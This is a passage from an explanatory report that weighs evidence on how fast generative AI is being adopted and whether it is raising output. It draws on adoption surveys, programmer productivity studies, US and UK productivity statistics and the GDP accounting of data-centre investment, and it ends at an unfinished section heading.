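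These cases are much weaker evidence that AI must be slow. After three slow cases out of three, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a few trials, puts the chance that the next is also slow at (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80 per cent. Even that figure assumes the cases are independent of one another and comparable to AI. But the computer boom depended on electricity, and David's *Computer And Dynamo* (1989) stresses that each transition depends on its own circumstances. Historians also chose these technologies because they eventually succeeded, so the cases can't show how often promising inventions fail.

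None of the three technologies added as much as 2 percentage points a year to growth in the periods that Crafts measured. If AI had a similar effect, growth would be far from explosive. But people had to design better steam engines, and in 1995 they still had to decide what to do with computers. Those who expect explosive growth predict that AI will do both kinds of work, which no technology in the historical record has done.

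## Whether AI is being adopted faster than the internet was

Even if AI never does its own research, people could still adopt it faster than they adopted earlier technologies. The most quoted evidence that they have done so comes from the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They reported that almost 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code on request) in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out.

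Bick, Blandin and Deming have repeated their survey every quarter since the first one. As they explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, they ask people with jobs whether they use generative AI at work and, separately, whether they use it outside work. Anyone who answers yes to either question counts as a user, however rarely they use it.

About 5,000 people take part in each wave. They belong to an online panel and earn a couple of dollars per questionnaire, so they may be keener on technology than most people. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) weight the answers to match the government's main labour survey. They also checked their ChatGPT figures against a survey that drew addresses at random and included people without internet access, and the two agreed closely.

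The table compares the technologies at the same age, counted from the first mass-market version of each. The last AI figure comes from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, where the economists publish their results.

| Years since first mass-market version | Generative AI | Internet | Personal computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 45% | about 20% | – |
| About 3 | 55% | – | 20% |
| Almost 4 | 61% | – | – |
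| About 5 | – | about 40% | – |
| About 12 | – | – | about 40% |
| 20 | – | 75% | 66% |

The economists' first report put AI use in August 2024 at 39.4 per cent, and their current series gives 44.6 per cent for the same quarter. Such estimates can evidently be off by several points, but AI's lead over the other two technologies is much larger than that.

### Where the 53 per cent comes from

Many people also know the result as 53 per cent adoption in three years. That figure appears in Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which calls it "population-level adoption" but doesn't specify the population. Secondary accounts disagree about whether it covers only Americans or a wider group.

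A footnote to the chart gives the source of the 53 per cent as Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey, with the waves of each year pooled. The figure is therefore the share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI at all. The four waves of 2025 gave 48.0, 51.9, 54.5 and 55.9 per cent, which average 52.6.

The 53 per cent figure is very unlikely to be a global rate. That share of humanity would be more than four billion people, while ChatGPT had about 900 million regular users in 2026, according to Harvard Business Review's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026*.

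The same chapter ranks the United States 24th in the world, with an adoption rate of only 28.3 per cent, a figure that comes from Microsoft. Our World in Data (2026) explains that Microsoft starts with usage data from its own products, then adjusts for the devices people own, internet access and population. The figure's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how well Microsoft can estimate what people do on other companies' devices.

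For the United States, the survey figure is probably closer to the truth. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that about half of American adults used chatbots in October 2026. A figure lower than Bick and colleagues' 61 per cent would be expected, since Pew's sample includes people over 64 and its question covers only chatbots.

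### Which year to count from

Bick, Blandin and Deming measure the adoption of personal computers from August 1981, when IBM released its PC, and of the internet from April 1995, when the National Science Foundation retired its backbone network and commercial traffic took over. They measure AI adoption from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Pew found that 14 per cent of American adults were already online in 1995, so counting from that year makes the internet's adoption look fast. Counting from 2022 does the same for AI, because OpenAI had offered developers access to GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, since 2020. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* considers GPT-3 a possible starting point but rejects anything earlier, because older language models were much less useful. The next table shows how long each technology took to reach half of its American survey group,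 recalculated using Pew's figures for the internet and Bick and colleagues' for AI.

| Technology | Starting point | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 2.5 |
| AI | GPT-3, 2020 | 5 |
| Internet | Commercial traffic, 1995 | 5 |
| Internet | World Wide Web, 1991 | 9 |
| Internet | ARPANET, 1969 | 31 |

A sensible comparison counts AI and the internet from similar stages, and by that measure AI was adopted faster. It took half as long as the internet counting from the first version with mass appeal, and a little over half as long counting from the first version that enthusiasts could use. Mismatched starting points give results ranging from a tie, if AI is counted from GPT-3 and the internet from 1995, to AI being twelve times as fast, if they are counted from ChatGPT and ARPANET.

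Adoption speeds can also be compared without choosing a starting date for either technology. The internet took about five years to go from 14 per cent of adults to half. AI went from almost nobody to half in two and a half years, so it must have gone from 14 per cent to half faster than the internet did.

AI's lead may be smaller in a better-matched sample, because Pew's internet surveys included people over 64. Pew found about half of adults using chatbots in October 2026, when ChatGPT was almost four years old. Usage may have reached half earlier, so by Pew's count AI took at most four years to get there, compared with five for the internet.

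Most of AI's lead over the internet dates from its first two years. Between August 2024 and August 2026, the share of working-age Americans who use AI rose by about 8 percentage points a year, compared with an average of about 7 points a year for the internet between 1995 and 2000.

### No new machine to buy

AI spread fast partly because it runs on devices people already own. In 1981 the most basic IBM PC cost about $1,600, roughly a month's income for a typical American household. Going online in 1995 required a computer, a modem and a subscription. People can try a free chatbot before they decide whether it is useful, whereas a family had to decide that before spending a month's income on a computer.

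ChatGPT's early growth is more fairly compared with that of other free or cheap online products than with the internet's. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, faster than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Epoch AI names two products that may have grown faster, the mobile game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads. Neither changed how the economy works, so fast early growth is poor evidence that a product will.

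Newer technologies have generally spread faster than older ones, so Epoch also asked whether AI is just continuing that trend. It fitted a line to data on American households and found that the time a technology took to reach 70 per cent of them fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. Extending the trend to 2022 predicts that a new technology would take about 12 years to reach half of households. AI reached half of working-age adults in less than a quarter of that time.

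The trend is based on a small number of products, mostly household electronics. Epoch kept only those that had reached 70 per cent adoption by 2005, when its data ended, which excludes the internet. Epoch also compares household adoption of these products with individual use of AI, which probably understates AI's lead. A family of four with one television counts as a household that has adopted television, but if only one of them uses ChatGPT, that counts as one adopter among several people.

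### Use at work

AI's early lead was much smaller at work than at home. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 28 per cent of workers used AI after two years, compared with 25 per cent who used PCs after three. An October 2025 revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* still concluded that AI had spread as fast as the PC at work, but faster overall than either the PC or the internet.

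AI has since overtaken PCs at work as well, because PCs spread more slowly after their quick start. According to the tracker, AI reached about 44 per cent of workers in a third of the time PCs took. This does not show how AI compares with the internet at work.

In Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, the share of workers using AI for their jobs rose from 33.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 40.5 per cent in August 2026. One lower reading does not establish a lasting decline, and the share also dipped at the end of 2024 before rising again.

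Adoption rates are much lower under a stricter definition of use. In the first survey, 10.6 per cent of workers had used AI every workday of the previous week. Gallup surveyed 21,648 American employees in August 2026 and found that 16 per cent used AI daily and 32 per cent used it at least a few times a week, according to Exame's *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026). Frequent use is growing quickly, however. The share using AI at least a few times a week was 11 per cent in 2023 and 19 per cent in June 2025, according to Gallup figures quoted by Epoch.

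To estimate how much people use AI, Bick and colleagues ask them how many days they used it in the previous week and for how long. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that people used AI in 4.1 per cent of all American work hours in the third quarter of 2024 and 6.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. By August 2026 the share had fallen to 5.3 per cent, or about two hours of a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. These estimates are rough because people choose from ranges of time instead of giving exact amounts. In 2025 the economists could only place the late-2024 share between 1 and 7 per cent.

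If users work about as many hours as everyone else, dividing the hours by the number of users gives the share of their working hours in which they used AI: 12 per cent in 2024 (4.1/33.3) and 14 per cent by the spring of 2026 (6.3/45.2). Most of the increase in hours of AI use therefore came from new users. Earlier users may have increased their use more than the average did, since newcomers who use AI lightly bring the average down.

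Even 14 per cent may be too high. ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software, analysed 443 million hours of work at 1,111 organisations and found that 57 per cent of AI users spent less than 1 per cent of their hours in AI tools. Its customers are not typical employers, and time spent in an AI tool is not the same as time spent on a task with AI's help. A worker who pastes a chatbot's draft into a document and edits it for an hour might report an hour of AI use, while the software records two minutes.

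AI use is also "widespread but shallow" across occupations, as Bick and colleagues put it. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 per cent of workers use AI, but the share exceeds 70 per cent in only one occupation in six and for no single task. They find that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and suggest that people first learn it for one obvious purpose and then try it on others. If so, people should use AI for more tasks over time, even if the number of users stops growing.

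### Between one firm in ten and nine in ten

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary far more than estimates of how many individuals do. The US Census Bureau has the best data, because it surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. It originally asked whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", a narrow question to which a bakery that used ChatGPT only for advertising could answer no. EIG, an American think tank, reports that the share of firms answering yes to that question rose from 4.6 per cent at the start of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025.

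On 17 November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any business function", and the reported adoption rate jumped to 17.3 per cent. The writer Dror Poleg warns against reading that jump as growth, and he charts the series with a break where the question changed. Without the break, adoption would appear to have risen by almost three quarters in two months.

Growth since the change has been slower. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 17 to 20 per cent between December 2025 and May 2026. Large firms are well ahead. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports a rate of 40.7 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees in October 2026. A year earlier, a widely shared chart of the old series appeared to show large companies giving up on AI.

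Most firms are tiny, so a count of firms gives little weight to the larger ones where most people work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Other surveys find higher numbers because they cover different people. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

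| What the survey counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 | 10% |
| US firms using AI in any function | November 2025 | 17% |
| US workers whose firm uses AI in any function | Around the end of 2025 | 32% |
| US businesses that pay for AI, among customers of the card company Ramp | September 2026 | over 50% |
| Executives in four countries whose firm uses AI | Early 2026 | 69% |
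| Organisations in a McKinsey survey | 2025 | 88% |

The Ramp figure comes from FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Epoch is wary of it because Ramp's customers include many technology and finance companies and probably adopt new products early. The Census figures, which are the lowest in the table, are the safest for a claim about the whole economy.

European firms seem to use AI about as much as American firms, or slightly less. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of firms used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent in 2024. Its figures exclude firms with fewer than ten employees, which the American series includes, so an equal rate would mean less adoption in Europe. Adoption is rising quickly in some countries. Podnikatel.cz's *Zdvojnásobil se počet českých firem, které používají AI* reports that the number of Czech firms using AI has doubled,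 and that 31 per cent now use it to produce text, code or speech.

These surveys began long after firms had gone online, so they cannot show whether businesses are adopting AI faster than they adopted the internet. The claim that AI has spread faster is based on surveys of individuals.

### Why people are ahead of their employers

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, while about 41 per cent of workers said they used it for their jobs. Firm size explains only part of the gap. Even if everyone at those firms used AI, they would make up only 32 per cent of workers. The surveys cover slightly different groups and periods, but the remaining gap suggests that many people use AI at firms that do not report using it. A manager may not know, for example, that the bookkeeper asks a chatbot about spreadsheet formulas.

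Personal use has also grown faster than use at work. From August 2024 to August 2025, the share of working-age Americans using AI outside work rose from 36.0 to 48.7 per cent, while use at work rose from 33.3 to 37.4 per cent of the employed, according to figures in SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. Someone using AI to plan a holiday needs no permission and loses little if the answer is wrong, whereas a firm faces the legal and technical obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

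Bick and colleagues find signs of these obstacles in their data. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than one would expect from the tasks AI can do, and the economists suggest that privacy and compliance rules may hold them back. Workers with a lot of autonomy tend to use it more than expected. Outright opposition from employers seems less important. Workers in the *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, said their employers were twice as likely to support AI use as to oppose it.

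### Users, tokens and revenue

The companies' own figures cover the whole world and can show how heavily people use AI as well as how many use it. Epoch collected press reports on ChatGPT's users, and the table adds the share who paid.

| Date | Total users | Paying users | Share paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 110 million | 6 million | 5.5% |
| December 2024 | 350 million | 16 million | 4.6% |
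| April 2025 | 500 million | 20 million | 4.0% |

The number of users more than quadrupled in 15 months, but the share willing to pay fell. In April 2025, about 96 per cent used the free version, which limited their access to the best models. At the standard price of $20 a month, 20 million subscribers would bring in $4.8 billion a year.

Other figures suggest that the average user was doing much more. Sam Altman wrote in October 2024 that the number of tokens OpenAI processed had grown fiftyfold in under a year. Since ChatGPT's users had grown about threefold at most, Epoch estimates that tokens per user may have risen by up to 20 times. But Altman did not say which tokens he counted, and longer answers from the models would raise the total even if people's use did not change.

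Revenue is harder to inflate in that way, because customers pay only if they think the service is worth the price. It also includes payments for agents that work unattended, which a survey of workers' hours would miss. According to Epoch, the combined annualised revenue of the major AI companies grew more than tenfold in about two years, to several billion dollars. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than actual sales over the past year. None of these figures for users, tokens or revenue comes from audited accounts.

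Adoption cannot grow at its early pace for much longer, because 61 per cent of working-age Americans already use AI. The number of users in that group can rise by less than two thirds before it includes everyone. The share of work hours in which people use AI could still rise almost twentyfold from its August 2026 level. People took up AI quickly because it was free and easy to try, so we can infer little from that speed about how soon they will rely on it for most of their work.

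## Whether faster tasks become more output in firms

A worker who finishes a task sooner with AI adds to her firm's output only if she uses the saved time productively and the firm can sell the result. Programming offers the best evidence on how much these time savings raise output, because programmers adopted AI early and the software they use records every step from the first line of code to the finished product.

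### Experiments on single tasks

Early experiments mostly found large gains. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let a random half use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users took about 40 per cent less time, and graders rated their work higher. In another experiment, 95 programmers each wrote a small web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type, took 56 per cent less time. Both experiments used short, self-contained tasks, which suit AI well.

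METR's trial of early 2025 used real work instead. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The sample is small, but their mistake is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

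METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, according to Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools*. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for programmers from the first trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits. Neither result rules out a slowdown, because the confidence intervals run from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the first group, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the second.

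The second trial probably understates the gain. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR explains that many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not measure time reliably when people ran several AI agents at once.

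Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and cut it by 4 per cent for the other six. If she submits only those six to the trial, METR measures a saving of 4 per cent, although AI would save her about 22 per cent of her time across all ten. METR concludes that the tools of late 2025 probably sped programmers up, but that the trial cannot show by how much. Such trials will become harder to run as fewer people agree to work without AI.

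### A company that set out to double its output

Trials of single tasks also leave out what colleagues do with the work afterwards. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a whole software company for 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check, and merging it adds the changes to the product.

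The data cover 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests. In early 2025 the average active programmer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

AI use by individuals explains only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. By this measure, output rose by about 12 per cent when a programmer started using AI, and the gain had grown to 46 per cent by April 2026. The rest of the increase happened across the whole company in the same months, possibly because of better AI models or pressure from the target. With other statistical methods, the estimated average gain over the whole period ranges from 14 to 42 per cent, and the lowest estimates are not clearly different from zero.

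The programmers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes increased more than new features did, but the company's records do not show whether the programmers were fixing old faults or ones AI had just introduced.

The extra code piled up at the review stage. The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers, whose share of pull requests checked rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to merge, once a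 person had begun reviewing them, than others of similar size. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, people close most pull requests written with AI without any explicit review.

The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes than before, so quality did not collapse. But He and colleagues could not measure the damage from security holes or badly designed programs, which can go unnoticed for years.

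Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose about twentyfold in nine months, partly because programmers were switching to it from another tool. It was still small compared with a salary, at $856 a month per programmer, so the time people need to check code probably limits the company more than the price of AI does.

He and his colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound, because the company put no limit on AI spending and had plenty of new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Banks and airlines that depend on decades-old software may therefore gain less.

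The results from other firms are mixed. A study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, cited by He and colleagues, found that they produced about 40 per cent more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, though people may also use AI more when they have more to do. A study of a public-sector organisation found no significant change.

Gains may be larger at the companies that make AI. Epoch AI asked AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes to OpenAI's public Codex project without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates.

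### From lines of code to software people use

Even a merged pull request is not yet something a customer can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

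The table combines the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. Each figure compares output about six months after adoption with what it would have been without the tools.

| What the programmer produces | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
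| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions of a program) | 1.3 times |

AI often writes longer code than a person would for the same job, so part of the drop in gains from lines to commits is not lost output. The gain shrinks little between commits and pull requests, because agents can open pull requests themselves. The larger drop comes afterwards, when people have to review the changes, make them work together and decide whether a version is ready to publish. Commits rise by 180 per cent, but releases by only 30 per cent.

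The 30 per cent may understate the gain in finished software, because a team that publishes monthly can put twice as many features into each version without publishing more often. The 180 per cent may be too high, because programmers often pick up new tools when they are about to be busy. Those who adopted Docker, a tool that does not use AI, were still making 23 per cent more commits months later.

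An earlier study found a much smaller effect. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million commits (saved changes to code) by 160,000 programmers. They estimate that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions (small blocks of code) in the United States, but that this raised programmers' code output by only 3.6 per cent. The 3.6 per cent figure is an average that includes programmers who hardly used AI, and most of the data predate coding agents.

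Demirer and colleagues also estimated how easily extra code can substitute for scarce human work at the later stages. They found an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. The estimate comes from a simplified model fitted to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. In that model, even unlimited free code would raise releases by less than 10 per cent if people did all the later work as before.

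Agents that work alongside programmers have already raised releases by 20 per cent. They have also raised the number of pull requests about three times as much as the model predicts, probably because they have taken over some of the later work too. The steps that people still do limit how much software gets finished, but that limit rises as AI becomes able to do more of them.

Customer demand may also limit output. Apple's store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new extensions for Google's Chrome browser more than doubled between 2023 and mid-2026. But total use of each month's new apps and extensions, measured by ratings or downloads in their first three months, did not rise in Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store.

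Total use is an imperfect test because people have limited time for their phones, so a better app can replace a worse one without increasing the total. Most new apps do not appear to be winning users this way, however, since the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or people just have not found them. The store figures also leave out the software that firms write for themselves or sell to other businesses.

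The supply of books has grown in a similar way. Demirer and colleagues cite research that found AI tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while their average quality fell.

### What executives report

Few firms outside the software industry can count their output this precisely, so researchers survey their executives. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 per cent said AI had not changed their firm's sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90 per cent saw no effect on employment. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) puts the average productivity gain so far at 0.29 per cent.

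One would expect gains this small from such light use. American employees in the survey averaged 1.8 hours of AI use a week. If AI made them 25 per cent more productive during those hours, their output over a 40-hour week would rise by only about 1 per cent, which an executive could easily miss. The survey also ended in January 2026, before much of the increase at the company that He and colleagues studied.

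The executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a per cent a year. American executives expect about 2.3 per cent, and American employees 0.9 per cent. On average, the executives expect output to rise by 0.8 per cent and employment to fall by 0.7 per cent, so roughly half of the productivity gain would come from producing more and half from employing fewer people. The executives know their firms well and have no obvious reason to exaggerate, but they have little experience to base a forecast about AI on.

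Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives at about the same time for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, and got a more optimistic answer. On average, the executives thought AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8 per cent in 2025. But when the researchers calculated the gain from the changes in revenue and employment that the same executives attributed to AI, it was about 0.8 per cent in finance and other highly skilled services, and 0.4 per cent elsewhere.

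Baslandze and colleagues think the missing revenue will probably come later, because a firm may improve its product months before it sells more of it. That is plausible, especially since the gains were largest at firms that used AI to develop products or reach customers. But the executives could be overestimating the gain, as METR's programmers did. Staff may also be spending the time they save on work that brings in no money.

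In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88 per cent of organisations used AI, but this is weaker evidence because an organisation can use AI without gaining from it. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, and Baily and colleagues describe the survey as a convenience sample with many large corporations.

### Late gains or limited gains

Effects may be small so far because firms have not yet reorganised their work, in which case the larger gains will come later, as in the J-curve. The company that He and colleagues studied fits this explanation fairly well. Its output hardly changed when it announced its target, but doubled over ten months, while programmers used AI more and the company rebuilt its review process.

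Alternatively, human work and limited demand may keep the gains small even after firms reorganise. The small rise in releases and the flat use of new apps support this view. But even if customers want no more of its product, a firm can still raise output per hour by making the same amount with fewer people. This makes the economy grow only if those people find other productive work.

These explanations are hard to separate by watching one firm over time, because its staff gain experience while the AI models improve. In their study, He and colleagues could not separate the two effects. Demirer and colleagues tried to do so by following programmers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The programmers' gain fell and then levelled off while they used two successive versions of Anthropic's Opus model, and rose sharply when a third came out. This suggests that a better model,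 rather than practice, raised the gain, which counts against both the idea that firms mainly need time and the idea of a fixed human limit.

A better test would compare similar firms at the same date, with access to the same models, where some reorganised around AI two years earlier and others have only just begun. Researchers would need to measure finished output per hour, such as revenue adjusted for prices, instead of pull requests. If a lack of reorganisation is limiting output, the early firms should turn much more of their extra speed on individual tasks into finished output. If human work or demand is the limit, both groups should see similarly small gains.

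Well-managed firms may reorganise sooner, which would make reorganisation look more effective than it is. A company could avoid this problem by giving more reviewers to randomly chosen teams. If those teams then released more software that customers used than the other teams did, review had been limiting their output. If they only merged more pull requests, the limit would be testing, deciding what to build or what customers want.

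## What productivity and job statistics show so far

American output per hour has grown faster since 2023 than in the years before the pandemic. Most of the extra growth came from new equipment and from firms using their workers and machines more intensively, and only a little came from better ways of working.

US output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output grew by 3.7 per cent and hours worked by 0.1 per cent. But quarterly rates are erratic. In BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the rate for all businesses rose from −1.0 per cent at the start of 2025 to 5.2 per cent two quarters later. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour outside farming rose by 2.1 per cent.

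American productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.1 per cent, so growth has recovered from a slump but is not unusually fast.

BLS will probably raise its third-quarter productivity figure, because it calculated the figure before the Commerce Department raised its estimate of GDP growth for the quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent on 25 November (RTTNews, *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3*, 2026). Businesses outside farming produce about 76 per cent of GDP. If the whole revision comes from their output and hours worked stay the same, productivity growth would be about 4.8 per cent for the quarter and 2.4 per cent for the year.

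### Output per hour and efficiency

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco splits the growth of output per hour into four parts:

growth in output per hour = more capital per hour + a more skilled workforce + harder use of people and machines + total factor productivity

The third part, which economists call utilisation, is easy to mistake for progress. If a delivery firm gets busier, its drivers may make twelve deliveries an hour instead of ten with the same vans. Output per hour rises by 20 per cent, but the firm's methods have not improved, and the gain disappears when orders fall. The bank therefore subtracts an estimate of utilisation before it reports total factor productivity.

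Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, compares three periods. The last row of the table is the difference between the first two.

| Growth a year, US business | 1996–2004 | 2005–22 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Total factor productivity, adjusted for utilisation | 2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Capital, skills and utilisation | 1.3 points | 1.0 points | 1.8 points |

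Output per hour has grown one percentage point faster since 2023 than it did from 2005 to 2022, but total factor productivity accounts for only 0.2 points of the difference. During the computer boom, output per hour grew 1.8 points faster than it did from 2005 to 2022, and total factor productivity accounts for 1.5 points of that difference. Businesses bought a lot of equipment in the 1990s too, but they also became much more efficient.

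The latest figures are weaker still. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts adjusted growth at −0.42 per cent over the year to mid-2026, with falls at an annual rate of more than 2 per cent in both of the last two quarters. American firms are unlikely to have lost so much know-how so quickly, so part of the fall is probably measurement error or, as in the J-curve, work on reorganisation that the statistics don't count. Still, the figures show nothing like the fast productivity growth of the late 1990s, which fits Frey's view that AI may do less for productivity than computers did.

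The computer boom was hard to recognise at the time, though. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model in which the economy switches between long periods of fast and slow productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57 per cent chance that the United States is in a fast period based on output per hour, and 21 per cent based on total factor productivity. When the bank's economists ran the model with only the data up to 1997, two years into the boom, the results were also uncertain, and output per hour again gave the higher probability. They take this as a reason for "cautious optimism". But one earlier case is weak evidence, and total factor productivity has fallen since they ran the model.

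Li also checked whether the industries that use AI most (professional services, information, finance and education) account for the faster growth. Of these, only professional services contributed more to productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 than before the pandemic. If AI were behind the recovery, the pattern would probably be clearer, although output in finance and education is hard to measure.

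Immigration could also bias the estimates, according to the Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026*, because BLS corrects its job counts using employers' unemployment-insurance reports, which leave out unauthorised immigrants. If the official figures miss some of the hours people work, they overstate output per hour, and they overstate its growth when the number of missing hours increases.

### Britain

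British productivity has also picked up. Output per hour was 2.5 per cent higher in July to September 2026 than a year earlier, according to News Anyway's *UK output per hour rises 2.5 per cent year on year* (2026). Output rose by 2.0 per cent while hours fell by 0.5 per cent.

The improvement disappears over a longer period. Output per hour was 8.8 per cent above its 2019 average, a rise of about 1.2 per cent a year, which is slightly less than the 1.3 per cent average from 1997 to 2024. That 1.3 per cent figure was 1.1 per cent before the Office for National Statistics recently changed how it counts hours. The office advises users to look at long-term trends instead of single quarters.

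### Data centres and imported chips

AI can raise GDP in two ways that are easy to confuse. Building a data centre adds to GDP immediately, even if nobody ever uses it. Using AI adds to GDP only when it helps people produce more or when customers pay for it.

AI spending was an important part of the strong third-quarter growth. Business investment grew at an annual rate of 21.8 per cent, its third straight quarter of double-digit growth, according to HeadTopics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正*. Consumer spending grew by 4.2 per cent, led by rich households whose shares had risen before a sell-off in AI stocks began. So AI may also be raising GDP through the stock market, an effect that could reverse quickly.

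Much of the investment goes on equipment made abroad, mainly in Taiwan and elsewhere in Asia. Suppose an American company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported servers. GDP adds up what everyone in the country buys, adds exports and subtracts imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion, the value of the construction and other work done in the United States. Statisticians subtract the imports because the investment figure includes goods made abroad, not because imports make the country poorer. An American company such as Nvidia still earns income from designing the chips, and that income belongs in American GDP.

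Estimates of AI investment's contribution to growth differ widely, partly because some do not subtract imports. Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that information-processing equipment and software, about 4 per cent of GDP, accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025. His figure includes ordinary computers and software and does not deduct imports, so treating it as AI's contribution to the economy would count a lot of Taiwanese production as American. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, deducted imports and put the contribution of AI investment to growth in 2025 at basically zero. The two estimates cover different periods and types of spending, so they do not mark the ends of a range.

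Spending also has to keep rising to keep adding to growth. If it rises from 1 to 2 per cent of GDP in one year, and all of it goes to domestic production, it adds a percentage point to growth that year. If it then stays at 2 per cent, it adds almost nothing the next year, even though just as much is being built.

### What the use of AI might be adding

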